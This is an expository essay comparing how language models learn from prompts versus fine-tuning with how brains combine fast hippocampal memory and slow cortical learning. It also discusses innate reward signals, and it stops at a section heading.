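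In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni gave people and a transformer the same kind of puzzle. They showed what a few invented words meant, for example that "dax" stands for a red circle and "dax fep" for three red circles, then asked for the meaning of new combinations such as "wif fep". The transformer, which had trained on a long series of these puzzles with different meanings each time, did about as well as people and made similar mistakes. But people had not needed that practice, and the transformer did badly when a problem called for longer answers than any in its training.

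People learn a simple rule better when related examples are grouped together, but they learn material without such a rule better when the examples are mixed. Jacob Russin, Ellie Pavlick and Michael Frank found the first pattern in in-context learning and the second in learning through weight changes. In 2025, Jacques Pesnot-Lerousseau and Christopher Summerfield trained people and transformers to respond to a query in a sequence. Both applied the rule to new cases after training on varied examples, but relied on memory after training on repeated ones. Only the people benefited from seeing the varied examples early.

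These similarities support the idea that people also have a fast and a slow way of learning. But they only concern what each learner gets right or wrong under different conditions, and a network can match people on that while needing far more training.

### The same facts in a prompt and in the weights

If the fast learner is more efficient than the process that built it, a model should learn more from facts in its prompt than from gradient steps on the same facts. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). One of their datasets describes invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of the film "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. In the test, the model read a description and had to choose the matching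 name from four options.

The model was nearly always right when its prompt contained all the descriptions, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. The fine-tuned model scored below the 25% expected from guessing because it favoured other names that had come after their descriptions in training, whatever description it was given. Its near-zero score therefore exaggerates the failure somewhat, but even 25% would be far below its score with the prompt.

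The advantage of context was smaller in other tests:

| What the model learned | From the prompt | From fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of celebrities, then reversed | Nearly all correct | Nearly all wrong |
| 100 comparisons of invented creatures, then reversed | Better | Worse |
| 69 pairs of premises, then their conclusions | Much better | Somewhat above chance |
| Facts about 110 invented categories, then reversed or combined | Moderately better | Above chance on reversals |
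| The same facts, then questions about a category with only one known fact | Hardly better | Poor |

Facts in the dataset of categories support one another, which may explain why fine-tuning didn't fail completely on reversals there. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" has a second way to associate eagles with birds. The model did better with the prompt than with fine-tuning, even though the prompt contained only about an eighth of the documents. The rest were left out because the full set was repetitive and long contexts confused the model.

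On some questions, including those that required combining two facts, a smaller version of the model did worse with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, performance with the prompt fell considerably. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) finds that small GPT-2-style models struggle to reverse a father–son relation even when the prompt states it. As with the BabyLM networks, small or lightly trained models may not have learned to use context flexibly.

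In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found a similar gap with more realistic material. They wrote 75 fictional news items and 375 questions about the items' consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) × y, and a related question requires computing the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Models with 3 to 32 billion weights answered such questions well when the item was in the prompt, but poorly after ordinary fine-tuning on it. Models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion weights did poorly either way.

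Park and colleagues also found that in-context learning can prevent learning in the weights. Training models on questions and answers about each news item worked well, but when the item itself was placed before each question during training, the models learned almost nothing that lasted. The item makes the answers easier to predict, which shrinks the gradient. If a model gives the correct token a probability p, the gradient with respect to that token's score has size 1 − p. Without the news item, p might be 0.1 and the gradient 0.9. With it, p might be 0.99 and the gradient 0.01, which is 90 times smaller. A textbook that states a definition and then applies it for ten pages may therefore teach a network less than its length suggests.

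### What gradient steps leave out

A model that shows the reversal curse can still have the facts in its weights. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts, then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason from memory before answering. On questions that required combining two facts, the model did about as well as it did with all the facts in its prompt. The reasoning also worked for a second set of facts that the reinforcement learning had not covered.

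Direct reversals remained hard. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned model failed even with 16 attempts at each question. With reasoning, it could list celebrities it remembered, recall what each had done, and stop when one matched the description. This sometimes worked, because each check used the fact in its original direction. But it had to think of the right name first, and it sometimes misremembered a description, so it still did much worse than with the prompt. People have a milder form of this problem. Many can understand a foreign word but can't produce it when they need it.

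Gradient descent doesn't have to produce the reversal curse in this form. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), networks trained by gradient descent to fill in masked words suffer less from it. Chaudhry and colleagues suspect that the transformer's design and next-token prediction cause the curse. Lampinen and colleagues got similar improvements by changing the data. They had a model write down what followed from the facts in its prompt, then fine-tuned on both the original facts and these inferences. The fine-tuned model often did better than a model learning from the prompt, although the facts already implied all of the inferences.

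*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) relates the problem to a difference between networks and animals. Rats that wander through a maze when neither hungry nor thirsty ignore the food and water there. When they later become hungry or thirsty, they go straight to the right place, so they must have learned where the food and water were before they needed either. The researchers argue that gradient descent mainly prepares a network to use information in the ways that occur in training, and they tested this on small transformers trained from scratch.

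In one experiment, a network learned 20,000 facts such as "X contains Y", along with the reverse of 19,800 of them. It could recall facts in the forward direction and reverse a fact in its prompt, but it scored close to zero when it had to reverse the remaining 200 from memory. When the researchers put the relevant training document back into the prompt, together with some irrelevant ones, it did very well. A network given the same help got only about 12% right if no training documents had contained a fact in both directions.

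The researchers suggest that animals get similar help from episodic memory, the memory of particular events. Damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas, which are important for such memories, impairs this kind of learning in rats in some experiments but not in others. The researchers selected the relevant document for the network, whereas a brain has to find the right memory on its own. Still, the experiment identifies a way in which weight updates waste data, one that a larger network or thousands of similar examples won't necessarily fix.

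### Where fine-tuning learns more

Fine-tuning has an advantage when the pattern to be learned is spread over many examples. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) invented languages in which a grammar determined which strings of symbols were correct, and taught them to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. They measured how often a model rated a correct string above an incorrect one that was one edit away from being correct, so guessing scores 0.5.

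With the same number of examples, fine-tuning usually did better than in-context learning, and its lead grew as the number increased. After 512 strings, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. The comparison didn't match compute, since fine-tuning could go over the same strings up to 50 times, but repeating strings in a prompt made performance worse. Gradient steps were the more sample-efficient way to learn here, though all the models were small by current standards and a leading model might learn more from the prompt.

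Instructions can also make fine-tuning much more efficient. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) estimates that one instruction is worth 100 examples. *Latent learning* cites related experiments in which models trained on a function's code could later execute it, though success rates in such tests are usually low. People learning a procedure from a manual also gain more from an instruction than from another worked example, so comparisons that give people instructions but give networks only examples favour people.

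Researchers disagree about how to measure any of this. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a lower loss doesn't show that a model has learned more from fine-tuning than from a prompt, because both the weights and the input differ, which is why they compared correct with incorrect strings. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) does compare losses. If ℓ is the number of bits it costs to predict a text, the gain from a document D on later questions Q is

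gain = ℓ(D) + ℓ(Q) − ℓ(D followed by Q)

Suppose the document takes 500 bits to encode, the questions take 40 on their own, and the two together take 512. Reading the document then saves 28 bits. The saving from fine-tuning is the drop in the number of bits needed to encode the questions. Some of either saving may come from matching the style of the answers, so the method also separates a context's content from its form. Applying a measure like this to people's learning as well would be more useful than counting tokens, but nobody can read a person's probabilities directly.

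### Tasks unlike the training data

One reading of these results, argued in the LessWrong post, is that gradient descent can build a sample-efficient learner. A leading model can often pick up a new notation from one example, use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once, and follow a project's coding conventions within a session. On this view, the same network looks inefficient when it starts from random weights and efficient when it starts from good representations, so the inefficiency comes from the starting point.

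Patel, who thinks learning through weight changes remains inefficient even after pretraining, also points to robotics. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while AI systems trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't handle complex, open-ended work. A text model has learned little that would help it pick up this skill in context, because text contains very little information about the forces and timing of a movement. But a person has been moving two arms since birth, so this comparison, too, can't distinguish a better learning rule from better preparation.

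A fairer test would use tasks that neither learner was prepared for. The invented grammars come fairly close. After learning one language, models had to judge strings from five others whose rules differed more and more from the first. They did well only on the closest language, whether they learned by fine-tuning or from the prompt. Changing the symbols while keeping the grammar also affected performance, and learning from the prompt was worst with tokens that the model had rarely seen in pretraining. Such changes wouldn't affect a learner that inferred rules from the examples alone, but they affect people too, as Dubey's redrawn video game showed.

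Lampinen and colleagues also invented a mathematical procedure loosely modelled on differentiation. For example, it turns 5x² into 7x⁴ by adding the exponent to the coefficient and raising the exponent by two. With few examples, the model learned the procedure better from its prompt than from fine-tuning. It did about as well on new combinations of expressions as on those in the examples. The procedure was new, but it used familiar elements (powers, sums and substitutions).

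In-context learning may therefore consist largely of recombining what pretraining taught, but recombination can still cover many new tasks. For example, three choices with ten options each make 1,000 possible tasks. A network that has learned the 30 options could identify a new combination from about ten examples that each provide one bit of information. People probably do something similar when they use what they know about keys and ladders to learn a game. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that a large model may now match people at this. It is hard to test what a model could do without familiar ingredients, because its pretraining covers so much of what people have written, and it is just as hard to test this in adults, who also have prior knowledge to draw on.

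The clearest limit is context length. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a million tokens would hold about 25 days of a person's language. Someone who spends three years learning carpentry keeps what they learned in the first month and builds on it. A network can do this only if it has a much longer context, a way to retrieve the right parts of its past, or weight updates that preserve what it learned in context. Gradient descent can already produce a fast learner for short tasks made of familiar parts, which contradicts the strongest claim against it. It is still unclear whether it can produce one that keeps learning as efficiently for years.

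## Keeping what was learned quickly

A new employee who hears a colleague's name on Monday usually still remembers it on Friday, and perhaps years later. A language model can use the name at once if it appears in the prompt, but loses it when the session ends, because in-context learning doesn't change the model's weights.

Training the model on the name is the obvious remedy, but a small gradient step barely stores one fact, and a large step disturbs whatever else the same weights encode, just as fitting one fruit receipt spoiled the prediction for the other. Brains have the same problem, since each synapse contributes to many memories. According to one influential theory, mammals avoid this problem by using two memory stores that learn at different speeds.

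### A fast store and a slow one

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) set out this theory in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* to explain an odd pattern of memory loss. Surgeons had removed much of the hippocampus and some nearby tissue from both sides of patient HM's brain. Afterwards he couldn't remember new events, or those from the weeks and months before the operation, but his older memories and intelligence seemed intact. So the hippocampus is necessary for forming memories of events, but older ones must be stored somewhere else.

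Experiments with rats suggest that memories come to depend less on the hippocampus over time. Rats that lost the hippocampal system within a day of an experience later behaved as if the experience had never happened. Rats that lost the system after a longer delay remembered much better. Fading alone would have made the older memories weaker, so how or where the brain stored them must have changed. This change takes days or weeks in rats, but it seems to take 15 years or more in some people.

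According to the theory, an experience produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and the hippocampus immediately stores a compressed version of that pattern through large changes to its synapses. Later, a fragment of the experience, such as a colleague's face, can bring back the whole pattern, first in the hippocampus and then in the cortex. The hippocampus can also reactivate the pattern during rest or sleep, which is called replay. Each reactivation changes the cortical synapses slightly, until the cortex can produce the pattern without the hippocampus.

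There was already some evidence for replay. In recordings from 50 to 100 hippocampal cells in rats, cells that fired together while the animal explored tended to fire together in the sleep that followed, but not in the sleep before. But McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that they had little direct evidence of these patterns reaching the cortex.

People with hippocampal damage can still learn gradually. They get better at tracing a figure seen in a mirror, and after studying strings of letters from an invented grammar, they judge new strings as well as people without the damage. Fine-tuned language models were similar in that they learned invented grammars very well but often couldn't use single facts flexibly. On this comparison, gradient descent is a reasonable model of the slow store, and today's models lack a fast store that lasts.

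### Why the slow store has to be slow

Memories end up in the cortex, but it doesn't learn them quickly. McClelland and colleagues explained why with a neural network simulation that the psychologist David Rumelhart had devised. The network receives a thing and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and has to switch on every correct answer, here "grow", "move" and "fly". It learned by gradient descent, making 500 passes over a mixed set of facts about plants and animals.

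Each plant or animal produced a pattern of activity in a layer of eight units. At first, the oak's pattern was closer to the canary's than to the pine's. After 200 passes, the network had separated plants from animals, and after 500 it had also separated trees from flowers and birds from fish. Nobody had specified these patterns, although the training data included statements such as "a robin is a bird". The patterns developed because small weight changes added up where facts agreed and cancelled out where they didn't.

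Once a network has learned the patterns that related things share, it can learn about a new one from fewer examples. After further training on only the fact that a sparrow is a bird, the network also gave the right answers about what a sparrow has and can do, wherever its answers for robins and canaries agreed.

Next, the researchers taught the network about the penguin, a bird that swims but can't fly. When they presented this fact repeatedly on its own, the network learned it quickly but began to classify all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. When they mixed the penguin in with the old facts, the network learned it much more slowly, with hardly any damage to what it had learned before.

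Mixing old examples in with new ones requires more processing. Suppose a network needs 100 exposures to learn a new fact and has already learned 1,000 others. If each pass includes every fact once, the network has to process 100,000 old examples to learn one new fact. It also needs access to those old examples. In the theory, the hippocampus preserves the new memory in the meantime and passes it to the cortex a little at a time, between other experiences.

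In an earlier experiment, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network a list of word pairs, such as "locomotive" with "dishtowel". They then taught it a second list that paired the same first words with new ones, so that "locomotive" now went with "banana". People who learn two such lists still recall more than half of the first. The network lost virtually all of the first list before it got a single answer right on the second. Researchers usually call this kind of loss catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting.

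Engineers can reduce how much new learning overwrites old learning by making each fact use a different, small set of units. But then learning about robins no longer helps with sparrows, because the two patterns don't overlap. McClelland and colleagues concluded that a single memory store can't be good at both protecting individual facts and generalizing across them.

The networks in these simulations were tiny, and all the facts about living things had to pass through the same eight units. A large language model has far more room to keep facts apart, and can sometimes reproduce a page after training on it once. McClelland and colleagues argue that the problem affects any system that learns by adjusting connection weights. Their evidence from brains is an unpublished observation that very repetitive movements can blur the brain's map of a hand or other body part, and that varied exercises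 can restore it. This evidence is suggestive, but it concerns motor skills rather than facts.

### Learning in a single lap

The theory works only if the hippocampus can store an event the first time it happens. In most older accounts of learning at synapses, two neurons must fire almost simultaneously many times. Since 2017, neuroscientists have described a much faster process in the hippocampus, called behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity.

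A place cell in the hippocampus fires when an animal is at a particular spot, called the cell's place field. Input from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex can set off a long electrical signal, called a plateau potential, in the cell. Synapses active within several seconds before or after the signal then change strength. A mouse running at 20 centimetres a second covers 60 centimetres of track in the three seconds before the signal. On the next lap, the cell starts to fire as the mouse approaches the spot where the signal occurred.

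Researchers can produce the same effect by injecting current into a cell. *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis* describes what happens when they do this at one location and then at another. If the locations are close together, the new place field replaces the old one, but if they are far apart, the cell keeps both. So new learning can overwrite old learning even in the fast store.

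Wu and Maass (2025) reduced this process to a simple rule in *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)*. Each synapse has a strength of either 0 or 1. For each new memory, about 0.5% of the storing cells, chosen at random, have a plateau potential. In those cells, every synapse with an active input has a 50% chance of switching to the other value. The rule uses no measure of error, and the receiving cell doesn't have to fire. After one presentation of each item, the model could recall it from an incomplete version. It also stored similar items as patterns that were less alike than the items themselves, as human memory seems to do.

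In the model, using few cells for each memory helps protect older memories. A synapse with an active input has a 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0025 chance of switching for each new memory. After about 277 memories that use the same input, it is more likely than not to have switched at least once. If each input takes part in only one memory in a hundred, this takes about 28,000 memories. The hippocampus also uses few cells at a time, and *Place field dynamics in retrosplenial cortex compared to hippocampus* notes that the sets of cells it uses in different surroundings overlap about as little as chance would predict.

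A cell can change in a single event after the animal has already had many similar experiences. In *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, silent cells acquired their place fields within one lap, but the mouse had already run about 23 laps on average. Many other fields form the first time an animal enters a new place, so the hippocampus can record something immediately.

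### How long the record lasts

Vaidya, Li and colleagues (2025) followed the same hippocampal cells for a week in *Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus*. Ten mice ran about 126 laps a day on a treadmill and learned from a light which of two places would have a reward. Only about 35% of the place cells from the first day had the same place field on the second, and about 6% kept it every day until the seventh.

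The more days a place cell had been active, the more likely it was to be active again, usually at the same spot. Over the week, cells with fields from earlier days appeared 2,284 times, compared with the 490 expected if a new random set of cells had been active each day. Cells that stayed stable for more than two days were especially common around the rewards and the light, and after five days their share of all active place cells had almost tripled.

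Even these stable cells mostly had to form their fields again every day. They started each session firing weakly or not at all at their usual spot, until a new plateau potential restored the full response. Vaidya and colleagues conclude that a cell's memory consists largely of a higher chance of forming the same field again, and much less of synapses that stay fixed.

This makes the contrast with language models less sharp. The mice ran nearly 900 laps in the week, so the lasting part of the record formed with a lot of practice. The study covers one region of the hippocampus, and the cortex may have held a steadier memory of the track. Even so, one-shot plasticity explains how a brain can record an event at once, but it doesn't by itself explain how a person can remember a name a year after hearing it once.

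### When the cortex learns fast

The slow store can sometimes learn quickly. In 2007, Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues spent several weeks teaching rats which flavours of food went with which places in an arena. The rats then learned two new pairs in a single trial. They lost these new memories if the researchers damaged the hippocampus three hours after the trial, but kept them if the damage came two days later. So the memories had stopped depending on the hippocampus within 48 hours, which ordinarily takes longer.

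Dharshan Kumaran, Demis Hassabis and McClelland took account of such findings when they updated the theory in 2016. In their view, the cortex can learn new information quickly if it fits what the animal already knows. For example, a network that has learned about robins and canaries can learn about sparrows with few changes to its existing knowledge, because sparrows fit the same pattern. Penguins conflict with that pattern, so the network has to rearrange what it knows about other birds. The three researchers also suggested that replay can favour rewarding or surprising events, which would let an animal learn more from a rare danger than from many ordinary events.

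If they are right, much of the speed of adult learning comes from prior knowledge, even when people retain what they learn. A carpenter who sees a new joint once may remember it because she already knows dozens of joints, while a beginner would have to see it repeatedly. A pretrained network might have the same advantage. That would fit the finding that fine-tuned Gemini was better at reversing facts that support each other than isolated facts.

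### Keeping the text and looking it up

The simplest way to give a network a memory that is both fast and lasting is to save what it has read and put the relevant part back into its input, which is called retrieval. Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Latent learning*, the study in which small transformers could reverse a fact given in their prompt but not one stored in their weights.

Another of their experiments used codebooks that each translated 40 symbols into others. The network was trained on every codebook's full definition and on encoding messages with it. For some codebooks, a few symbols never appeared in the training messages. The network could still reproduce the full definitions, and could use them to encode those symbols when the definition was in its prompt. But when it had to encode from memory a message made only of those symbols, it scored close to zero, whereas it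 did very well when the right definition was retrieved.

They also built a version of the rat experiments. A network learned to find 15 of the 20 objects in each of many mazes, and passed the other five many times without ever having to go to them. Retrieving earlier trips through the same maze made it significantly better at finding those five, though it still did much worse than on the objects it had practised finding. A new route may have to combine parts of several old ones, whereas a single remembered fact can be enough to answer a question.

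As with reversals, retrieval helped little unless the model had also been trained to use such information in context. Without that training, the score on the codebook test rose to only about 6%. A practical system would also have to find the right document itself, which is hard when the question and the useful memory share few words.

A million tokens stored as text take up about 4 megabytes. Storing a model's internal activity for the same tokens, so that it doesn't have to read them again, takes about 330 gigabytes if the model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each, at two bytes per number. Retrieving passages from the stored text saves that memory, but the model has to process the selected passages every time. In the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, the network received three to seven earlier episodes, so its input was roughly four to eight times as long if the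 episodes were of similar length.

Memories in such a store don't fade, but they don't change the network either, so a system that looks up the sparrow every time never develops a better pattern for birds. In terms of the theory, it has a hippocampus whose memories are never used to train the cortex.

Notes are a more selective version of the same idea. GPT-6 Astra scored lower on ARC-AGI-3 in the harness that kept only its notes, which suggests that a model can lose a lot when it keeps only notes, although the two harnesses may differ in other ways.

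### Writing the context into the weights

A model can also train on what it has read, but ordinary fine-tuning on a document teaches it little that it can use flexibly. Rewriting the document first works better. Training on the model's own inferences helped in the earlier experiments with invented celebrities. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues introduced SEAL, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write restatements that are useful to learn from. After training on these restatements, the model correctly answered 47.0% of questions about a passage without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone.

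This takes much more computation than reading. For each weight, a model needs about two operations to read or write a token and six to train on one. Reading a 1,000-token document once takes 2,000 operations per weight. Writing 20 restatements of the same length takes 40,000, and training on them once takes 120,000, for a total of about 80 times as many as one reading. Teaching the model to write good restatements takes additional computation. The model can then use the document in later sessions without reading it again, so the process may be worthwhile for a document that thousands of users will ask about.

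SEAL did not solve forgetting. As the model took in one passage after another, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones. We would expect this from the penguin simulation, since the new restatements were not mixed with the old. Many engineers do mix in old data, but then they have to store it and train on it again.

Test-time training makes the weight changes part of reading. Arnuv Tandon and colleagues developed a version in 2025 in which a model keeps training on next-token prediction as it works through a long text. If θ stands for the starting weights and ℓ for the prediction loss, the model's weights after reading a passage are

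θ′ = θ − η × (gradient of ℓ on the passage)

Pretraining then optimizes θ so that θ′ predicts the following text well. This is the same outer and inner loop structure as before, except that the inner loop now changes weights. The model has to be easy to improve by reading the passage, but it doesn't have to be good beforehand.

The memory in Tandon and colleagues' model stays the same size however long the text is. Full attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the computation per token keeps rising. Tandon and colleagues report that, on texts of 128,000 tokens, their model ran 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention and predicted the text about as well. But it was much worse at finding one exact detail in a long text. Its weights keep what helps prediction in general and lose details such as a phone number mentioned once, which are the kind of thing the hippocampus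 stores. The weight changes also last for only one text, so the method extends the context but does not yet provide a lifelong memory.

Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed a broader scheme, *Nested Learning*, in the same year. They treat a model as a set of nested learning processes that run at different speeds. In their architecture, some blocks of weights change often and others rarely. One block might update every 500 tokens and another every 50,000. The fast block can adapt to the current conversation, while the slow one changes only in response to patterns that last. New information can then pass through several stages instead of two. The models they tested were small by current standards, and good results on long texts don't show that such a system could keep learning for years.

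The 2026 experiment with 200 repeated worked solutions suggests that learning more from each example may also reduce forgetting. Also in 2026, training a model to reason from memory let it combine facts it had seemed unable to use, so part of what looks like forgetting may be a failure to recall.

### Whether replay counts as data

A person may learn from the same event many times if the brain replays experience at night. Suppose the hippocampus replays two seconds of experience once a second through eight hours of sleep. At that rate, its 28,800 replays would cover 16 hours of experience, enough to go over about one waking day once. If it concentrated on the most important 1% of the day, about ten minutes, it could repeat each moment 100 times.

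Replay, like a program's imagined games, brings in no new information from the world, so it doesn't add to the count of samples. But it does affect which networks can fairly be compared with a brain. Because a brain may replay some events dozens of times, ELC-BERT, which made hundreds of passes over its training text, is closer to it in this respect than a language model that reads most of its text once.

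Replay probably can't explain most of the gap in word counts, though. The gap is at least 55,000-fold, and by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, repeating text helps at most as much as having 16 times as much text. That formula describes simple repetition in language models, and a brain that chose what to replay, or recombined old events, might gain more. The number of repeats is also a poor guide to their value, since in the artificial problem with 1,000 unknowns, seeing each example a second time cut the number of examples needed a thousandfold.

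The theory of two stores doesn't require the cortex to have a better learning rule than gradient descent. In the simulations, the slow store learned by gradient descent and kept the new facts when they arrived in the right mixture. The hippocampal rule does differ from gradient descent, since it follows no gradient in Wu and Maass's model. But the hippocampus does a different job from the cortex, and engineers can do much of that job by saving text. Retrieval adds a second system of this kind, while self-written restatements, test-time training and Nested Learning keep gradient descent and change what it trains on, when it runs or which weights it affects.

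The brain's ability to remember single events is evidence against relying on one slow-learning store, but only weak evidence against gradient descent as part of a larger system. Transferring memories between stores may be the hardest part to reproduce. Retrieval leaves experience outside the network, and adding it through repeated training risks damaging other things the network has learned.

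## Innate rewards and the parts of the brain that learn from them

A language model learns to predict the next token because its designers chose that task as its loss. Evolution may have done something equivalent for the cortex and hippocampus by building in signals that make some outcomes feel good, others feel bad, and some sights and sounds hard to ignore. With the right signals, an animal might become competent after little experience, even if its synapses follow a learning rule no more sample-efficient than gradient descent.

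### Many losses instead of one

Marblestone's hunch about neglected loss functions goes back to *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016), which proposed that the brain reduces losses much as an artificial network does, but that it has many of them. One area might reduce errors in movement while another reduces surprise at what the eyes see. The losses would also change with age, so an infant's visual areas might first learn about simple contrasts and later about faces.

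They argued that this arrangement saves data. A child gets few explicit corrections and has to learn mostly from unlabelled experience. That experience is plentiful, but a general-purpose method for finding patterns won't necessarily find the ones the child needs, or find them in a useful order. For example, a child needs to recognise hands to understand what people are doing, but hands take up a small part of most scenes and keep changing shape. A network that learns the strongest patterns in a video may therefore learn about walls and furniture long before it learns about hands.

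In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman described a model that gets around this with one innate bias and no human labelling. The model starts with a crude detector for "movers", things that make something else move. Around a baby, these are mostly hands. The detector marks parts of the video as likely hands, and a second, trainable detector learns what hands look like from those marks. The second can become better than the first because it relies on appearance, so it can recognise a hand resting on a table. The model then learns to judge where a face is looking, on the assumption that people tend to look towards hands.

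Marblestone and colleagues call signals like this bootstrap cost functions ("cost function" is another name for a loss function), and suspect that animals have many of them. A duckling imprints on its parent, then uses the stored image to follow the parent while it learns to find food. Young indigo buntings memorise the constellations before they leave the nest, and later navigate by them when they migrate. The chicks that Wood raised with a single object also had a drive of this kind.

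None of this requires a replacement for gradient descent. Marblestone and colleagues think that purely local learning rules are too weak to explain what brains can do, and that the cortex probably approximates gradients through many layers. The difference from ordinary deep learning is that other parts of the brain compute the errors.

### How the word "spider" comes to cause a flinch

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the striatum. He thinks its connections start out more or less random, so its first outputs are useless. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth and changes little. It controls reflexes and sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem.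 On this account, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to make friends because their steering subsystems reward different things, although their cortices learn in much the same way.

However, many human rewards depend on concepts that no gene could specify. Marblestone told Patel that he would feel ashamed if he described another scientist's theory badly on a podcast, yet podcasts did not exist when the human brain evolved. Sutskever had said in his own interview that he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes such high-level desires. Marblestone thinks Byrnes has one, and used the example of a spider to explain it.

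The first part is an innate detector in the superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem, which can react when something small and dark moves quickly towards the body. The person flinches, and the flinch counts as a negative reward. But this detector can't respond to the word "spider", and the cortex can't take over its job at birth. Because the cortex learns from scratch, genes can't specify in advance which of its neurons will represent spiders, so they can't connect those neurons to the flinch. Byrnes concludes that the two subsystems need separate senses, an arrangement some neuroscientists had regarded as clumsy duplication.

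The second part is a predictor, which Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor. It learns to predict a flinch from whatever was active in the cortex a moment earlier. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes such predictors as supervised learning algorithms, located mainly in the amygdala and related areas. Each flinch serves as a training example, so nobody has to supply a label. After a few encounters, the predictor responds to the cortex's concept of a spider. Hearing "there's a spider on your back" activates the same concept, so the predictor predicts a flinch and the steering subsystem reacts, even though the innate detector has not detected a spider.

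A small calculation shows how the predictor could find the right concept. Suppose it adds up one weight for each active concept, all the weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. A spider appears in a dark corner and the person flinches, so the target and the error are both 1. The weights for "spider" and "corner" both rise to 0.5. The next day, the person passes the corner and nothing happens. The predictor had predicted 0.5, so the weight for "corner" falls to 0.25, and after another uneventful visit to 0.125. The weight for "spider" stays at 0.5 because that concept wasn't active on either visit. These are ordinary gradient steps, like the ones that adjusted the fruit prices.

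In a discussion of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a critic objected that the predictor should make people who see a spider afraid of everything else they have in mind at that moment, including the person next to them and the fabric of their clothes. Byrnes answered that attention shifts about ten times a second and that a spider draws attention involuntarily, so the cortex is mostly representing the spider when the predictor learns. If so, involuntary attention also reduces the data needed, because the person doesn't need several uneventful visits to stop fearing the corner where the spider was.

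The theory applies to social life in the same way. People react innately to faces, voices and the way others walk, and Byrnes thinks the steering subsystem combines these cues into a signal that means roughly "thinking of another person". Predictors can then associate that signal with a name or a memory. He warns in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that his examples are meant to show what kind of algorithm to look for, not to be complete or accurate.

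In an essay on the theory for Asterisk magazine, Marblestone adds that there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors. One estimates how rewarding a thought is overall, while others predict goosebumps, crying or running away. Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. He thinks a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers it when an animal detects mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as when somebody tickles a baby. A predictor could then extend the reaction to jokes, which involve milder and more abstract threats.

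### What fits in the genome

Counting connections strengthens Patel's argument that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. The genome's 750 megabytes are 6 billion bits, or one bit for every 25,000 synapses. A full wiring list would need about 36 bits per synapse to identify which of the brain's 86 billion neurons is at its end, so the list would be roughly 900,000 times longer than the genome. Patel also notes that only 1% to 2% of the genome codes for proteins, although some of the rest helps determine when and where cells make those proteins.

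Reward functions take up much less room in the genome. In his conversation with Marblestone, Patel compared a reward function to a single line of code. A thousand lines of 60 characters come to 60 kilobytes, less than a ten-thousandth of the genome. But a line such as "flinch if a spider is near" works only if something already detects spiders, and the detector has to come from the genome too. When Patel said this sounded complicated, Marblestone agreed and suggested that a large share of the genetic information for the brain goes into wiring the steering subsystem.

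A bigger cortex, by contrast, requires few extra genes. Marblestone compares it to a transformer, where the code for eight layers is hardly longer than the code for three. This may help explain why the human brain grew so quickly in evolutionary terms. Once social instincts let our ancestors learn from each other, a larger cortex would have been more useful, and evolution could enlarge it mostly by repeating existing structures.

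All this makes innate rewards plausible, but it doesn't favour them over other compact priors. The genomic bottleneck study, which Zador co-wrote, compressed the weights of artificial networks by several orders of magnitude, and some of the reconstructed networks did almost as well before training as fully trained ones. Fitting 5 trillion two-byte weights into the genome would require compressing them about 13,000-fold. Nobody knows whether a network with the abilities of a leading model would keep them after that much compression, but the genome's size alone doesn't rule out inherited wiring that is already useful for seeing or reasoning.

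Zador puts more weight on this inherited wiring than Marblestone does. Some animals clearly depend on it. The zebra foal in Karpathy's example runs before it has had time to learn from rewards. Human babies are helpless for months, so they have more time to learn, and rewards could matter more for them. The two views overlap because the steering subsystem is itself inherited wiring. Zador and Marblestone differ mainly over how much useful structure the cortex has before it starts to learn.

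Marblestone also mentions a compromise based on ideas from Doris Tsao, a neuroscientist who studies vision. A vision system could have built-in assumptions about objects, such as that they have surfaces and that near ones hide far ones. It might then need less training, even with a quite ordinary loss function.

### Cells, newborns and birdsong

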